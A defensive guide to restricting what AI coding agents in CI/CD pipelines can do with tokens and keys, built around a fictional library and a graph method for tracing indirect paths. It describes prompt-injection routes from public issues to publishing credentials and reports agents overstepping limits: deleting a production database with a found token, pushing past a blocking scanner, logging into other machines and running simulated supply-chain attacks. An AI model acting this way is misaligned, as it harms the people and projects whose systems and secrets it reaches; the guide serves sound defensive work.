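# Limiting what AI coding agents can do with software delivery credentials

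## What a coding agent holds inside a delivery pipeline

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software repository and acts on it through tools such as a shell, a file editor or the interface of the platform that hosts the code. Many projects run such agents inside their delivery pipeline, the automation that tests, builds, publishes and deploys software when code or other project data changes. Engineers call this CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery. The pipeline needs credentials. Some of its tokens and keys can change code, while others can read secrets, publish packages or replace a running service. An agent in the pipeline can use some of these credentials. Anyone who wants to limit what the agent can do with them, or judge whether someone else has limited it, must first know which ones it holds.

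### One change, from issue to deployment

The fictional open-source library harbourlog parses readings from tide gauges. Two people maintain it on GitHub. They publish it to a public package registry, from which other projects install it, and they run a small website on a rented cloud server to show what it does.

A stranger opens an issue, a public report or request, to complain that the library drops readings dated 29 February. Anyone with a free account can do this. The new issue starts a workflow, which is a file of automated steps in the repository. An event that starts a workflow is called a trigger, and this one is untrusted because a person without write access can cause it. A workflow consists of one or more jobs, each with its own permissions, and the machine that executes a job is called a runner.

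harbourlog's job starts an agent that reads the issue, labels it and replies. For the label and the reply the agent presents the job token, a credential that the platform creates for that one job. GitHub's name for it is GITHUB_TOKEN, and GitHub states in its documentation that its permissions stop at the repository containing the workflow and that it expires when the job finishes. The job also holds a key to the model vendor's service, which the maintainers keep among the repository's stored secrets.

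In the same job, the agent writes a fix, commits it and pushes it to a branch, a line of work separate from the main code. Pushing requires a job token with permission to write repository contents. A maintainer pushing from her own computer would use her SSH key or personal access token instead. The agent then uses the job token to open a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. When a maintainer comments on the pull request to ask for a review, her comment starts a second job with its own job token, in which an agent reads the change and posts remarks. She reads the remarks, checks the code herself and merges the change using her logged-in session, though a token with enough write access would also work.

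The remaining steps are automatic. The merge starts a build job, whose job token needs only read access to the code. A release job then uploads the new version to the registry with a publish token, and a deployment job uses a cloud key to replace the code behind the website. The maintainers created and stored the publish token and cloud key long ago. Both are standing credentials, which work until they expire or somebody revokes them. Publishing and deploying are credentialed actions, which succeed only because someone or something presents a token or key. At harbourlog, a merge causes the jobs to present them.

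### The four places an agent runs

The agent in that story ran in a pipeline job. It could have run in three other places, each of which would have given it access to different credentials.

On a developer's machine, an agent normally runs under the developer's own account. Miller and Shapiro (2003) complained in *Paradigm Regained* that ordinary operating systems give every program the whole power of the user who starts it, so that a game of Solitaire could read the user's email. A coding agent started from a terminal has the same power unless something confines it. It can read the SSH keys, registry tokens and cloud logins that have piled up in the developer's home directory, most of which have nothing to do with the task. However, there is usually a person at the keyboard. How closely that person watches varies a great deal. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of agent adoption on GitHub,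 describes a range from developers who approve each action by hand to agents that take a bug report and return a complete pull request.

In a pipeline job, the workflow file determines what the agent can reach. In a 2026 account of a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code action, Microsoft's threat intelligence team wrote that a runner may receive the repository's contents, the job token, cloud credentials, package publishing tokens and keys to outside services. Few jobs need all of these. For example, harbourlog's issue job has the job token and the model key, and its release job has the publish token.

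A vendor's hosted service runs the agent on the vendor's machines. The project's owner installs the vendor's application, and the platform issues the application an app token, which has its own identity (GitHub calls it an installation token). The agent cannot reach the developer's home directory, but the owner cannot inspect the machine that holds the token, and a single installation may cover many repositories.

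The remaining arrangement puts a tool server between the agent and the credential. This separate program holds the token and offers the agent a list of operations, such as "read an issue" or "open a pull request", often over a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The agent never sees the token, so it cannot leak it, but it can still ask the server to use the token. The level of protection therefore depends on which operations the server offers and what it checks before carrying them out.

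### Least privilege, confused deputies and authority

The usual rule for handing out credentials is least privilege, one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). Under this rule, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) still taught it from the original text. Saltzer and Schroeder mainly wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The rule also leaves fewer programs to audit if somebody misuses a privilege. In harbourlog, an agent that sorts issues has to read them and write labels and comments. It doesn't need a job token that can push code, and the maintainers gave it one only because the same job sometimes writes fixes.

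A program can have only the permissions it needs and still use them on behalf of the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because of that permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and no way to specify which to use for each file.

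In the pipeline version, a stranger cannot push code to harbourlog, but the issue agent can. If the stranger's issue asks for a change to the build script and the agent makes it, the platform checks the agent's token, which is valid.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that names a file and carries the right to write to it, so that the user's output could only go where the user was entitled to send it. Miller and Shapiro illustrated the difference with two Unix commands for copying a file. The command `cp` receives two file names, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. With `cat`, the user's shell opens the two files first and passes them in, so the program needs no other access. An agent given a repository-wide token and a sentence about what to fix works like `cp`. In an arrangement closer to `cat`, the agent would receive the relevant source files and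 return a proposed change, which a separate job would push.

The word "privilege" is also ambiguous. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) distinguishes permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which is every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs. In Miller's example, Alice may write to the system's password file and Bob may not, but Bob may talk to Alice, and Alice writes whatever he asks her to. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file without having permission. Miller thought it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle meant least permission or least authority, and he called the difference enormous.

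At harbourlog, the issue agent has no permission to publish, because the publish token is in another job. But no rule protects the main branch, and the agent can push to it with its job token. That push would not start the release job, because GitHub does not start new workflow runs for pushes made with the job token. However, the next time a maintainer merges anything, the release job packages the whole main branch, including the agent's commit. The agent therefore has authority to publish, with a delay, despite lacking the permission. This makes publishing one of its reachable actions, which are the single actions found by following the paths that lead out from its permissions.

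Miller argued that nobody can calculate authority exactly, because it depends on how every program along the way will behave. An analyst can still set an upper bound on it, most crudely by assuming that everything the permissions allow will happen. This method won't miss an open path, but it will flag many harmless arrangements as dangerous. A tighter bound takes account of programs whose behaviour is known, such as a release job that rejects commits without a maintainer's approval. Both methods err on the safe side, whereas a list of permissions alone can understate authority because it omits indirect paths.

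### The same token in a script and in an agent

The tighter bound is available only when a program's behaviour can be known in advance, as it can for the automation that agents replace. If the maintainers had given their overly permissive job token to an ordinary forty-line labelling script, they would have broken the principle of least privilege, but they could have read the script and seen that it never pushes code. As the Microsoft team pointed out, GitHub's workflows were built for this sort of predetermined automation, whereas an agent interprets natural language and decides at run time which action to take next. Because reading an agent's code does not reveal what it will do with a given issue, it is prudent to assume that it may take any action its tools and credentials permit.

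Strangers write part of the text that steers those decisions. In a prompt injection, an agent reads text in material such as an issue, a comment, a source file or a web page, and follows it as if it were an instruction from its operator. This works because a language model receives both the operator's instructions and the material to process as text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating it like SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately. Defences against prompt injection try to add a similar separation to a model that does not inherently distinguish instructions from data, so the agency preferred to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler,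 by contrast, could have kept its two file names separate. According to The Record, a security news outlet, the agency's author regarded prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can fully remove.

People attempt this in public repositories. Microsoft described one case in which an agent that handled issues could search the repository, read files and open pull requests. A stranger without write access filed an issue, written as a feature request, that led the agent to add hostile code to a documentation page and open a pull request with the change. The code would have run in visitors' browsers only if a maintainer or an automatic process had merged it.

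*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) notes that newer models are more resistant to instructions in issues and pull-request descriptions, but its tests on live workflows still found each of four vendors' agents open to at least one serious attack. The paper explains the stakes using Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta", which describes an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. A pipeline agent with a job token often meets all three conditions by default.

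An agent can also exceed its task with no attacker present. An agent asked to make a failing test pass may change the test, or the workflow that runs it, if its token allows that. Screening incoming text for hostile instructions doesn't prevent this, but a narrower token limits the damage whether or not there is an attacker.

### How many projects run agents this way

Most vendors package their agent as an action, a ready-made step that a workflow file can call by name. Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub's code in September 2026 and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex action and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI action. These counts don't measure how many repositories the files belong to or how often the workflows run.

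*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes et al., 2026) searched the workflow file histories of about 197,000 repositories with at least 300 commits and recent activity, chosen without regard to agent use. Of these, 6,345 (about 3%) had contained an agent workflow at some point, and 4,598 still did in early October 2026. Among repositories less than a year old, the share was 7.9%. An estimated 44% of adopters no longer have any detectable agent workflow after a year.

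In the same data, Ogenrwot and colleagues classed 38% of current agent workflows as review, 34% as triage and under 6% as writing code. The classification is automatic and approximate, but if it is roughly right, most of these agents have little need to push code.

Searching an organisation's workflow files for the three action names will miss many agents, because a workflow can also start an agent with a plain shell command or through GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system that generates the workflow file from a written description. The share of newly added agent workflows that used a vendor's action fell from 74% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third quarter of 2026, so an organisation that resembles this sample should expect the search to miss more than half of its recent ones. Half of the Codex workflows use the shell command, against a small minority of the Claude ones, so the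 September counts probably exaggerate Claude's lead, though hardly by enough to reverse it. Workflow files also don't show agents that run on developers' machines. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked for agents' marks in the commits themselves, and attributed about 850,000 commits to Claude Code and 1.1 million to GitHub Copilot's agent in a single snapshot of public code.

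## Listing the agent's identities, credentials and triggers

A search for agents ends with a list of workflows. To limit any of these agents, a maintainer also has to know what it can reach. She can record this in a table with one row per workflow, which she fills in by answering six questions:

1. Which identities does the agent act under?
2. Which credentials can its process read?
3. What does each credential permit?
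4. Who can start the agent?
5. What text does it read?
6. Where can it write publicly?

harbourlog has grown since its first agent. The library now consists of twelve packages for different makes of tide gauge, and the maintainers have split the old issue job in two. The repository contains four workflows:

- The triage workflow starts an agent on any new issue. This agent may read code and edit issues.
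- The fix workflow starts an agent when somebody applies the label `agent-fix` to an issue. This agent may write code and pull requests.
- The test workflow runs on every pull request and only reads code.
- The release workflow starts on every push to the main branch. It publishes the twelve packages, then uses the stored cloud key to assume a deployment role, a named set of permissions in the cloud account, and updates the website.

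Each agent has its own app and acts through an app token. The maintainers chose app tokens because GitHub does not run the tests on a pull request that an agent opens with the job token. The main branch is still unprotected.

### Identities and credentials

GitHub creates a job token for every job, even if the workflow doesn't use it. harbourlog's triage agent therefore has two identities on the platform: the app, whose name appears beside its comments, and the generic account behind the job token. Someone who looks only at the agent's posts would miss the second. The author's name on a commit doesn't reliably identify who made it, because whoever makes the commit can enter any name.

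Listing the credentials takes longer, because the list has to include those that nobody meant to give the agent. In a pipeline job, a good place to start is the environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Workflows often pass the model key this way. Each of the agent's tools needs a separate check, because one tool may be able to read credentials that another can't. Microsoft found that Claude Code's shell tool ran with secrets removed from its environment, but the file-reading tool could still read the environment variables of the agent's own process, including the model key. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.128, in May 2026, by blocking access to the files that exposed those variables.

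The checkout step, which copies the repository onto the runner, leaves another credential behind. By default it saves the job token on disk so that later Git commands can use it. Older versions write the token into the repository's Git configuration, and newer ones put it in a separate temporary file. An agent with an unrestricted shell can read the token in either place.

Secrets meant for other steps of the job belong on the list too. The runner's software holds them in memory, and on the Linux machines that GitHub supplies, any step can run commands as administrator. At harbourlog, an early step in each agent workflow uses the app's private key to create the app token. The token expires after an hour, but the key works until a maintainer deletes it. Only that early step receives the key, but the agent may be able to find it in the runner's memory. Logs and build outputs from previous runs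 can also contain credentials, since GitHub doesn't mask every secret in logs.

Credentials may also be stored in several places on developers' machines. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, lists `.env` files, which hold project settings, stored Amazon cloud logins, shell command history and the configuration files of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. It found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and verified that 2,117 were valid.

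Programs that an agent's software starts may also inherit credentials. GitGuardian describes a flaw in Amazon's Q Developer extension that the security company Wiz disclosed in June 2026. Without asking the developer, the extension started tool servers listed in a project's configuration file, and those servers received the developer's live cloud credentials. Amazon has since fixed the consent step.

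### Credentials that nobody gave the agent

The list should include forgotten keys in unrelated files, because an agent may find and use them. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes such a case from April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a private area for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched unrelated files, found a token for the company's account with Railway, a hosting provider, and used it to delete the production database and its backups.

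According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the company had not realised that the token allowed this, and the data was eventually recovered. The Verge advised caution because the story rests on the account of the founder, Jer Crane, and some details come from the agent's description of its own actions. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also treats the case as a report. If Crane's account is right, answering question 2 would have identified the token, and answering question 3 would have shown what it could delete.

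A malware attack in November 2025, the second named Shai-Hulud, showed how many credentials developer machines and pipeline runners can hold. The attackers planted self-spreading code in packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. When a developer or a pipeline installed an infected package, the code searched the machine for credentials and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian counted 33,185 unique secrets on 6,943 compromised machines, 59% of which were pipeline runners. It found more than ten secrets on 44% of the machines.

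A coding agent with an unrestricted shell has the same access as that malware, so the count is a fair guide to what an agent could have found on those machines. It is a less reliable guide to machines in general, because all of these had installed an infected package. GitGuardian tested the secrets within days of the attack and found that 3,760 still worked, though owners had probably revoked others by then. The share of machines that were pipeline runners is also uncertain and may be higher than 59%. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath*, which used a different method, placed only 23% of infections on developers' machines.

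Deleting a secret from one file may not remove it from the machine. Each live secret appeared in about eight places on average, including shell history, editor settings, cached tokens and build outputs (The Hacker News, 2026).

### Permissions, triggers, text and public outlets

A permission can allow more than its name suggests. On GitHub, a token with write access to a repository's contents can create releases and merge pull requests as well as push commits. A token with write access to issues can apply labels as well as post comments. The entry for each credential should also record when it expires and how many repositories, packages or cloud resources it covers. In an organisation with many teams, the entry also needs to name the credential's owner, so that people know whom to contact when it has to be revoked.

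The number of repositories the agent could read mattered in a test that GitGuardian describes, by the security firm Noma Labs. The agent read issues in a public repository and could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. A crafted public issue led it to copy a private repository's README file into a public comment. Nobody stole a credential, because the agent already had the access it needed.

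The trigger in the workflow file and a check inside the agent's own action can both determine who is able to start an agent. The trigger may be an untrusted event, such as a new issue. The action's check may turn away people without write access, but Microsoft ran its test with a setting that let them start the agent, and a maintainer should look for such settings. The maintainer should also list the programs that can start the agent, because one workflow's output may trigger another workflow.

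An agent often reads text written by someone other than the person who started it. When a maintainer asks for a review of a stranger's pull request, the agent reads the stranger's code and description. If it works from a copy of the stranger's branch, it may also load an instruction file that the stranger has changed. The agent can also receive text that the maintainer cannot see. Microsoft found an attempted prompt injection inside an HTML comment, which GitHub's issue page does not display but the model still reads.

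Public outlets include comments, pull requests, branches and releases. Job logs in a public repository are also public outlets, because anyone with a GitHub account can read them. A tool that fetches web pages is another outlet, since a request can carry data to the site it contacts. Microsoft points out that an attacker can read a public workflow file to see which outlets an agent has.

Several free programs help fill in the table. zizmor checks workflow files for risky settings, and OpenSSF Scorecard also does this as part of a wider check of a repository. TruffleHog, Gitleaks and GitGuardian's ggshield search files for strings that look like credentials.

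| Column | Where to look on GitHub | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Identities | Installed apps, deploy keys and collaborators in the repository's settings | Accounts with the package registry, cloud provider and model vendor |
| Credentials in reach | "Secrets and variables" in the settings; every mention of `secrets` in the workflow file | ggshield, TruffleHog or Gitleaks on the machine's files; zizmor for tokens that checkout saves |
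| Permissions | The `permissions` block in the workflow file; the default in the "Actions" settings; the app's installation page | The registry's token page; the role's policies in the cloud console; Scorecard for broad job tokens |
| Who can start it | The `on` block in the workflow file; the people and apps that can cause that event | The agent action's own access settings; zizmor for risky triggers |
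| Text it reads | The prompt and tool list in the workflow file | Logs of past runs |
| Public outlets | The tool list, read together with the permissions | The runner's network rules |

The secrets page shows names without values, which is enough for an inventory. The "Set up job" section of a job's log is the most reliable source for the permissions that the job token received. Anyone with hundreds of repositories can fetch secret names, deploy keys and app installations through GitHub's REST API.

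Credential scanners raise many false alarms. The Shai-Hulud malware used one such scanner, TruffleHog, and collected about 339,000 unique strings, but GitGuardian's filtering removed most of them. Workflow scanners detect only known bad settings. Checking whether a limit works in practice requires runtime tests.

### Agents that go beyond their instructions

Several cases from 2026 suggest that a maintainer should keep an entry even if the agent's prompt forbids the action.

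Some come from the model developers themselves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. For one task, a public benchmark for training small language models, the model had instructions to post results only to the company's Slack. It instead followed the benchmark's own instructions and submitted its results as a pull request in the public GitHub repository, although it was running in a sandbox meant to block outside access. OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it. Question 5 covers more than text from strangers because the conflicting instruction here came from ordinary documentation, with no attacker involved.

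In another case, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that ran an evaluation. After a scanner blocked its first attempt, it persisted with an authentication token. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole sessions. When staff replayed some earlier tasks with the new safeguards, the model still logged in to other machines in its user's part of the system without good reason. It also tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. The monitoring missed this incident and others in the replay, all of which OpenAI judged to be of low severity.

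An accident led the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, to measure how often agents overstep under pressure. In July 2026 it discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity exercises had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 10 such runs out of 122, and one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions.

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) then simulated similar situations in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. A model received a difficult hacking exercise with a defined set of targets. In the main tests, it started from a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the internet appeared to be reachable by accident. Other models simulated the response to every tool call, so nothing touched a real system. The team switched off the filters OpenAI normally uses to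 block such activity.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack on an outside open-source project in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, though the GPT-5.5 figure is based on fewer scenarios. Souly and colleagues regard the rates as lower bounds for this test because some runs ended only when the model had used up its budget.

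For the ten scenarios where Astra had most often gone wrong, the team added one line to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Without that line, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. The automated reply was always to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this as permission.

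These rates may not carry over to real systems. Astra often remarked that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes gave that as a reason for going ahead. Souly and colleagues still found the behaviour worrying, partly because Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later reported the same kind of attack in other recent models.

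Rates of misbehaviour were much lower in a test closer to everyday work, such as sorting harbourlog's issues, than in a hacking exercise that keeps failing. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* summarises OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, which produced 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra, about one in 1,600 tasks, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in one flagged case, of the kind question 2 is meant to anticipate, Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. Astra also drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

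Many of these agents had run into an obstacle, such as a mismatched credential at PocketOS or a blocked request at OpenAI. An agent may therefore ignore a credential in a hundred normal runs, then use it when something blocks its task. The answer to question 1 may also be incomplete, because an agent with open internet access may create new identities. Astra created its own accounts in some runs of AISI's simulation.

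### harbourlog's inventory

The maintainers have restricted the job token to reading code in all four workflows. Their completed table looks like this:

| Workflow | Identities | Credentials in reach | Permissions | Who can start it | Text it reads | Public outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage (agent) | Triage app; job account | Given: app token, model key. Findable: job token, app's private key | App token and private key: read code, edit issues. Job token: read code. Model key: paid model calls | Anyone with a GitHub account | Issues, comments, code | Issues, comments, labels, job log |
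| Fix (agent) | Fix app; job account | Given: app token, model key. Findable: job token, app's private key | App token and private key: write code and pull requests. Job token: read code. Model key: paid model calls | Anyone who can apply the label: both maintainers and the triage agent | The labelled issue, its comments, code | All branches including main, pull requests, job log |
| Test | Job account | Job token | Read code | Anyone who opens a pull request; newcomers need a maintainer's consent | No prompt; runs the code in the pull request | Job log |
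| Release | Job account; registry account; cloud role | Publish token, cloud key, job token | Publish 12 packages; assume 1 deployment role; read code | Anyone who can push to main: both maintainers and the fix agent | No prompt; builds whatever is on main | Package registry, website, job log |

All four jobs can also connect to any internet address, because GitHub's machines allow outgoing connections by default.

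The private keys could make access last longer, but they give the agents no permissions beyond those of the apps' tokens. Someone who obtained the triage app's token could edit issues for an hour, while someone who obtained its key could continue until a maintainer noticed.

The release workflow can publish any of twelve packages and assume one cloud role, which makes thirteen credentialed actions. Neither agent has a credential for any of them. However, the maintainers had expected only their own names under "Who can start it" for the fix and release workflows. They had planned to apply the `agent-fix` label themselves after reading each issue, and had forgotten that permission to edit issues includes permission to apply labels. The fix agent is in the release row because it can write code and the main branch is unprotected.

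## Tracing indirect paths to secrets, releases and deployments

The two unexpected entries in harbourlog's inventory together form a path from a stranger's issue to the package registry, because the triage agent can start the fix workflow and the fix agent can start the release workflow. A careful reader may spot this path in a table of four rows, but an organisation with hundreds of workflows needs a systematic way to find such paths.

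### A graph of what can cause what

One way to trace indirect paths is to turn the inventory into a directed graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). The nodes are identities, credentials, files, workflows and resources, such as a package or a cloud role. An edge from A to B means that whoever controls A can cause B to run or change, or can obtain B.

To work out an agent's authority, start with the set of nodes that its permissions let it control directly, and call this R(0). Then add every node that is one edge away from something already in the set, and repeat until a round adds nothing new:

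R(k+1) = R(k) ∪ { B : some A in R(k) has an edge to B }

Every round except the last adds at least one node, so a graph with n nodes needs at most n rounds. The final set is an upper bound on the agent's authority, and every credentialed action in it is reachable.

Because of prompt injection, the analyst should also assume that anyone who writes text an agent reads controls the agent. This assumption overstates the attacker's control, since a model will ignore some hostile instructions, but nobody can tell which ones from a workflow file.

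Some edges also have conditions. For example, pushing to a protected branch may require both write access and another person's approval. The analyst follows such an edge only when the set already contains everything it requires. Most useful controls add a condition that the agent cannot meet by itself.

Seven kinds of edge account for most of the indirect paths in a delivery pipeline:

| Control of | Can cause | In harbourlog |
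|---|---|---|
| A branch from which releases are built | A release | Yes: a push to main starts the release workflow |
| A label or comment | A run of another workflow | Yes: `agent-fix` starts the fix workflow |
| A workflow file | Use of the repository's stored secrets | No: neither agent's app may edit workflow files |
| An agent's output | Whatever a later script does with it | No: both agents act directly |
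| A shared cache | Code running in any job that restores it | No: the release workflow restores no cache |
| An identity token | Use of a role at a cloud provider or registry | No: the release workflow uses stored credentials |
| One person's token | Changes in that person's other repositories | No: no workflow holds a maintainer's token |

### From a stranger's issue to twelve packages

The triage agent's credentials allow it to read code, edit issues and call the model. Starting from there, the search proceeds as follows:

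| Round | What the search adds | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Issues, with their labels and comments | The triage app's token can edit them |
| 1 | The fix workflow and its agent | The `agent-fix` label starts the workflow |
| 2 | Every branch, including main, and pull requests | The fix app's token can write to them |
| 3 | The release and test workflows | A push to main starts a release, and a pull request starts the tests |
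| 4 | The publish token and the cloud key | The release job holds both while it runs code from main |
| 5 | Twelve packages and the deployment role | The two credentials give access to them |
| 6 | The website | The role can update it |

A seventh round adds nothing, so the search ends.

An attack along this path begins when a stranger opens an issue whose text steers the triage agent into applying the `agent-fix` label. The fix agent then starts, reads the same issue, commits the change the stranger wanted and pushes it to main. The release workflow publishes all twelve packages. GitHub checks a token at every step and finds it valid, because each agent does only what its permissions allow.

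Stealing the credentials added in round 4 could cause harm for longer than publishing a bad release. The release job runs the build script from main, and the fix agent can change that script. A changed script could copy the publish token and the cloud key to another machine, where they would still work after the maintainers removed the commit.

Each agent can therefore reach all thirteen of harbourlog's credentialed actions without permission to perform any of them directly. An analyst can also search backwards from a credentialed action to find everyone who can cause it. A search from "publish a package" passes through the release workflow, main, the fix agent, the label and the triage agent, and ends at anyone with a GitHub account.

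The graph doesn't show how likely any of this is. Two agents would have to follow the stranger's instructions, and either might refuse. But opening an issue is free, so the stranger can try many wordings.

### How the type of token changes the graph

The path depends on the agents' use of app tokens, which the maintainers chose for an unrelated reason. GitHub treats events caused by an app token differently from events caused by a job token, even when the two tokens have equal permissions.

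According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, most events that a workflow causes with its job token do not start another workflow. If the triage agent had applied the label with a job token, the label would have appeared on the issue, but the fix workflow would not have run. In GitHub's similar example, a workflow that labels new issues starts other workflows when it uses a personal access token, but not when it uses the job token. An app token has the same effect as a personal access token.

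There are two exceptions to the rule for job tokens:

- Two events that exist to start workflows on request, `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch`, always create a run. If a release workflow also has a manual start button, a job token with permission to send the request can start it.
- When a workflow opens or updates a pull request with its job token, GitHub creates the test run but holds it until someone with write access approves it.

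The harbourlog maintainers chose app tokens to avoid that hold, but it affects only the fix agent, because the triage agent opens no pull requests. With a job token, the triage agent could still label and comment, but its automatic path to the thirteen credentialed actions would end at the label. To get any further, a stranger would need a maintainer to apply `agent-fix` by hand.

A job token would limit the fix agent less, because the next maintainer to merge anything would still release the agent's commit unless somebody noticed it first. GitHub presents the rule as a way to stop workflows from starting each other in an endless loop. It was not designed as a security boundary, so a maintainer who relies on it for security should recheck the documentation occasionally.

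The two tokens also differ in whether they can edit workflow files, which GitHub keeps in `.github/workflows`. According to GitHub, an app with write access to repository contents also needs a separate "Workflows" permission, which its owner can grant or withhold. A workflow's author cannot grant this permission to the job token. In *Control permissions does not allow adding workflow files*, stefanbuck reported that a push was refused even though the job token had write access to both contents and actions. A later thread on Grafana's forum, *Getting permissions error from create-plugin-update GitHub Action*, describes the same limit.

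The extra "Workflows" permission deserves its own row in any inventory, because someone who can write a workflow file can add a job that requests any secret stored for the whole repository. They may not need access to main, since a push to another branch can start a workflow defined on that branch. An app with this permission can therefore often reach the publish token even when main is protected. harbourlog's apps lack the permission, but a workflow usually runs other files, such as build scripts and test settings, which ordinary write access covers. Withholding "Workflows" does not protect a secret if the job that holds it runs a script the agent can edit.

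### When a script acts on the agent's output

Suppose the harbourlog maintainers take away the triage agent's permission to edit issues. The agent now only proposes labels, and a simple script in a later job applies them. If the script applies any label it receives, the agent can still reach the fix workflow.

Wang, Hou and colleagues found this design in many projects, including OpenAI's Codex repository (*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, 2026). One job there put the title and body of each new issue into the agent's prompt and asked for suitable labels. Another job applied the labels the agent returned. The GitHub action that ran the agent had a setting to limit who could start it, but the workflow allowed everyone.

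The study distinguishes two patterns. In "Prompt-to-Agent", a stranger's text reaches the prompt of an agent that can act through its own tools. In "Prompt-to-Script", the text influences the answer of a model that may have no tools, and a later script acts on that answer.

The team built TaintAWI, a program that looks for both patterns by reading workflow files without running them. It searches a graph much like the one above, whose nodes are the steps and values inside a workflow. It marks text that an outsider can write, such as an issue's title, and follows the mark along the edges. If marked text reaches a model's prompt, the program also marks everything the model returns. It then discards paths that an outsider cannot use, for example because the workflow first checks that a maintainer started it. An instruction to ignore prompt injections does not count as such a check, because it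 works only if the model under attack follows it.

Wang and colleagues first examined 1,033 ready-made actions found in the AI category of GitHub's marketplace and through keyword searches. Of these, 453 let a workflow's author supply a prompt and 371 passed a model's output to later steps. Only 21, or 2%, had a setting to control who could start them. Among the ten most widely used, only the Claude Code and Codex actions had one.

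The team then ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It found a path from an outsider's text to a prompt or script in 881 workflows. An effective check blocked the path in 362 of these, and TaintAWI reported the other 519. The researchers reviewed each reported case by hand and judged 496 exploitable and 23 false alarms. They did not attack the live projects. Maintainers have so far sent 26 responses and accepted or fixed 24 of the reported cases.

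Most of the 496 cases do not involve a coding agent, since 393 use `actions/ai-inference`, an action that sends a prompt to a model and returns text. It appears in 795 of the workflows studied, so roughly half of its uses were exploitable. The Claude Code action had 13 cases in 5,212 workflows. Its built-in check on who starts it probably explains much of this gap. Across the whole sample, a check in the action protected 335 workflows, while a check added by the workflow's author protected only 56. Copying may have raised the count for `ai-inference`, as seven of the 26 cases that drew a response were in files named `summary.yml`.

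The study therefore gives strong evidence that maintainers let scripts use a model's answer without checking it, and weaker evidence about how many coding agents a stranger can steer. In Prompt-to-Script paths, the script can be fixed by making it check the answer against a fixed list. For example, harbourlog's labelling script could accept `bug`, `question` and `documentation`, and reject `agent-fix`.

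Because TaintAWI works by reading workflow files, it can report a path that a repository setting blocks, and it can miss one that runs through a complicated script or an action it does not recognize. The researchers checked 400 alerts that four other tools had raised and TaintAWI had not, and found 13 real vulnerabilities. The sample also leaves out workflows that start an agent only with a shell command, which are increasingly common.

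The paper recommends that authors give the agent only the issue's number and let it fetch the text through a restricted command, but this creates another blind spot. The stranger's words still reach the model, but no marked text enters the prompt, so a program like TaintAWI would probably report nothing.

TaintAWI also draws a separate graph for each workflow, and joins two workflows only where one calls the other directly. At harbourlog it could flag the triage workflow, but it would not follow the label through the fix workflow to the release. It ignores shared caches too, because attacks through them were outside the study's scope. An attacker could have used a cache to reach the publishing credentials of Cline, a widely used open-source coding agent.

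### Cline, February 2026

Pipelines often save downloaded libraries and other files in a cache so that later runs start faster. On GitHub, workflows that run on the default branch, usually main, can share a cache. If a job restores a cache and then runs something from it, whoever can write to the cache can run code in that job.

*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), on Cline's blog, describes how this exposed the project. On 21 December 2025, the team added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. A setting let any GitHub user start the agent, which had access to a shell. Its GitHub permissions looked modest because it could read the repository and write to issues but not push code.

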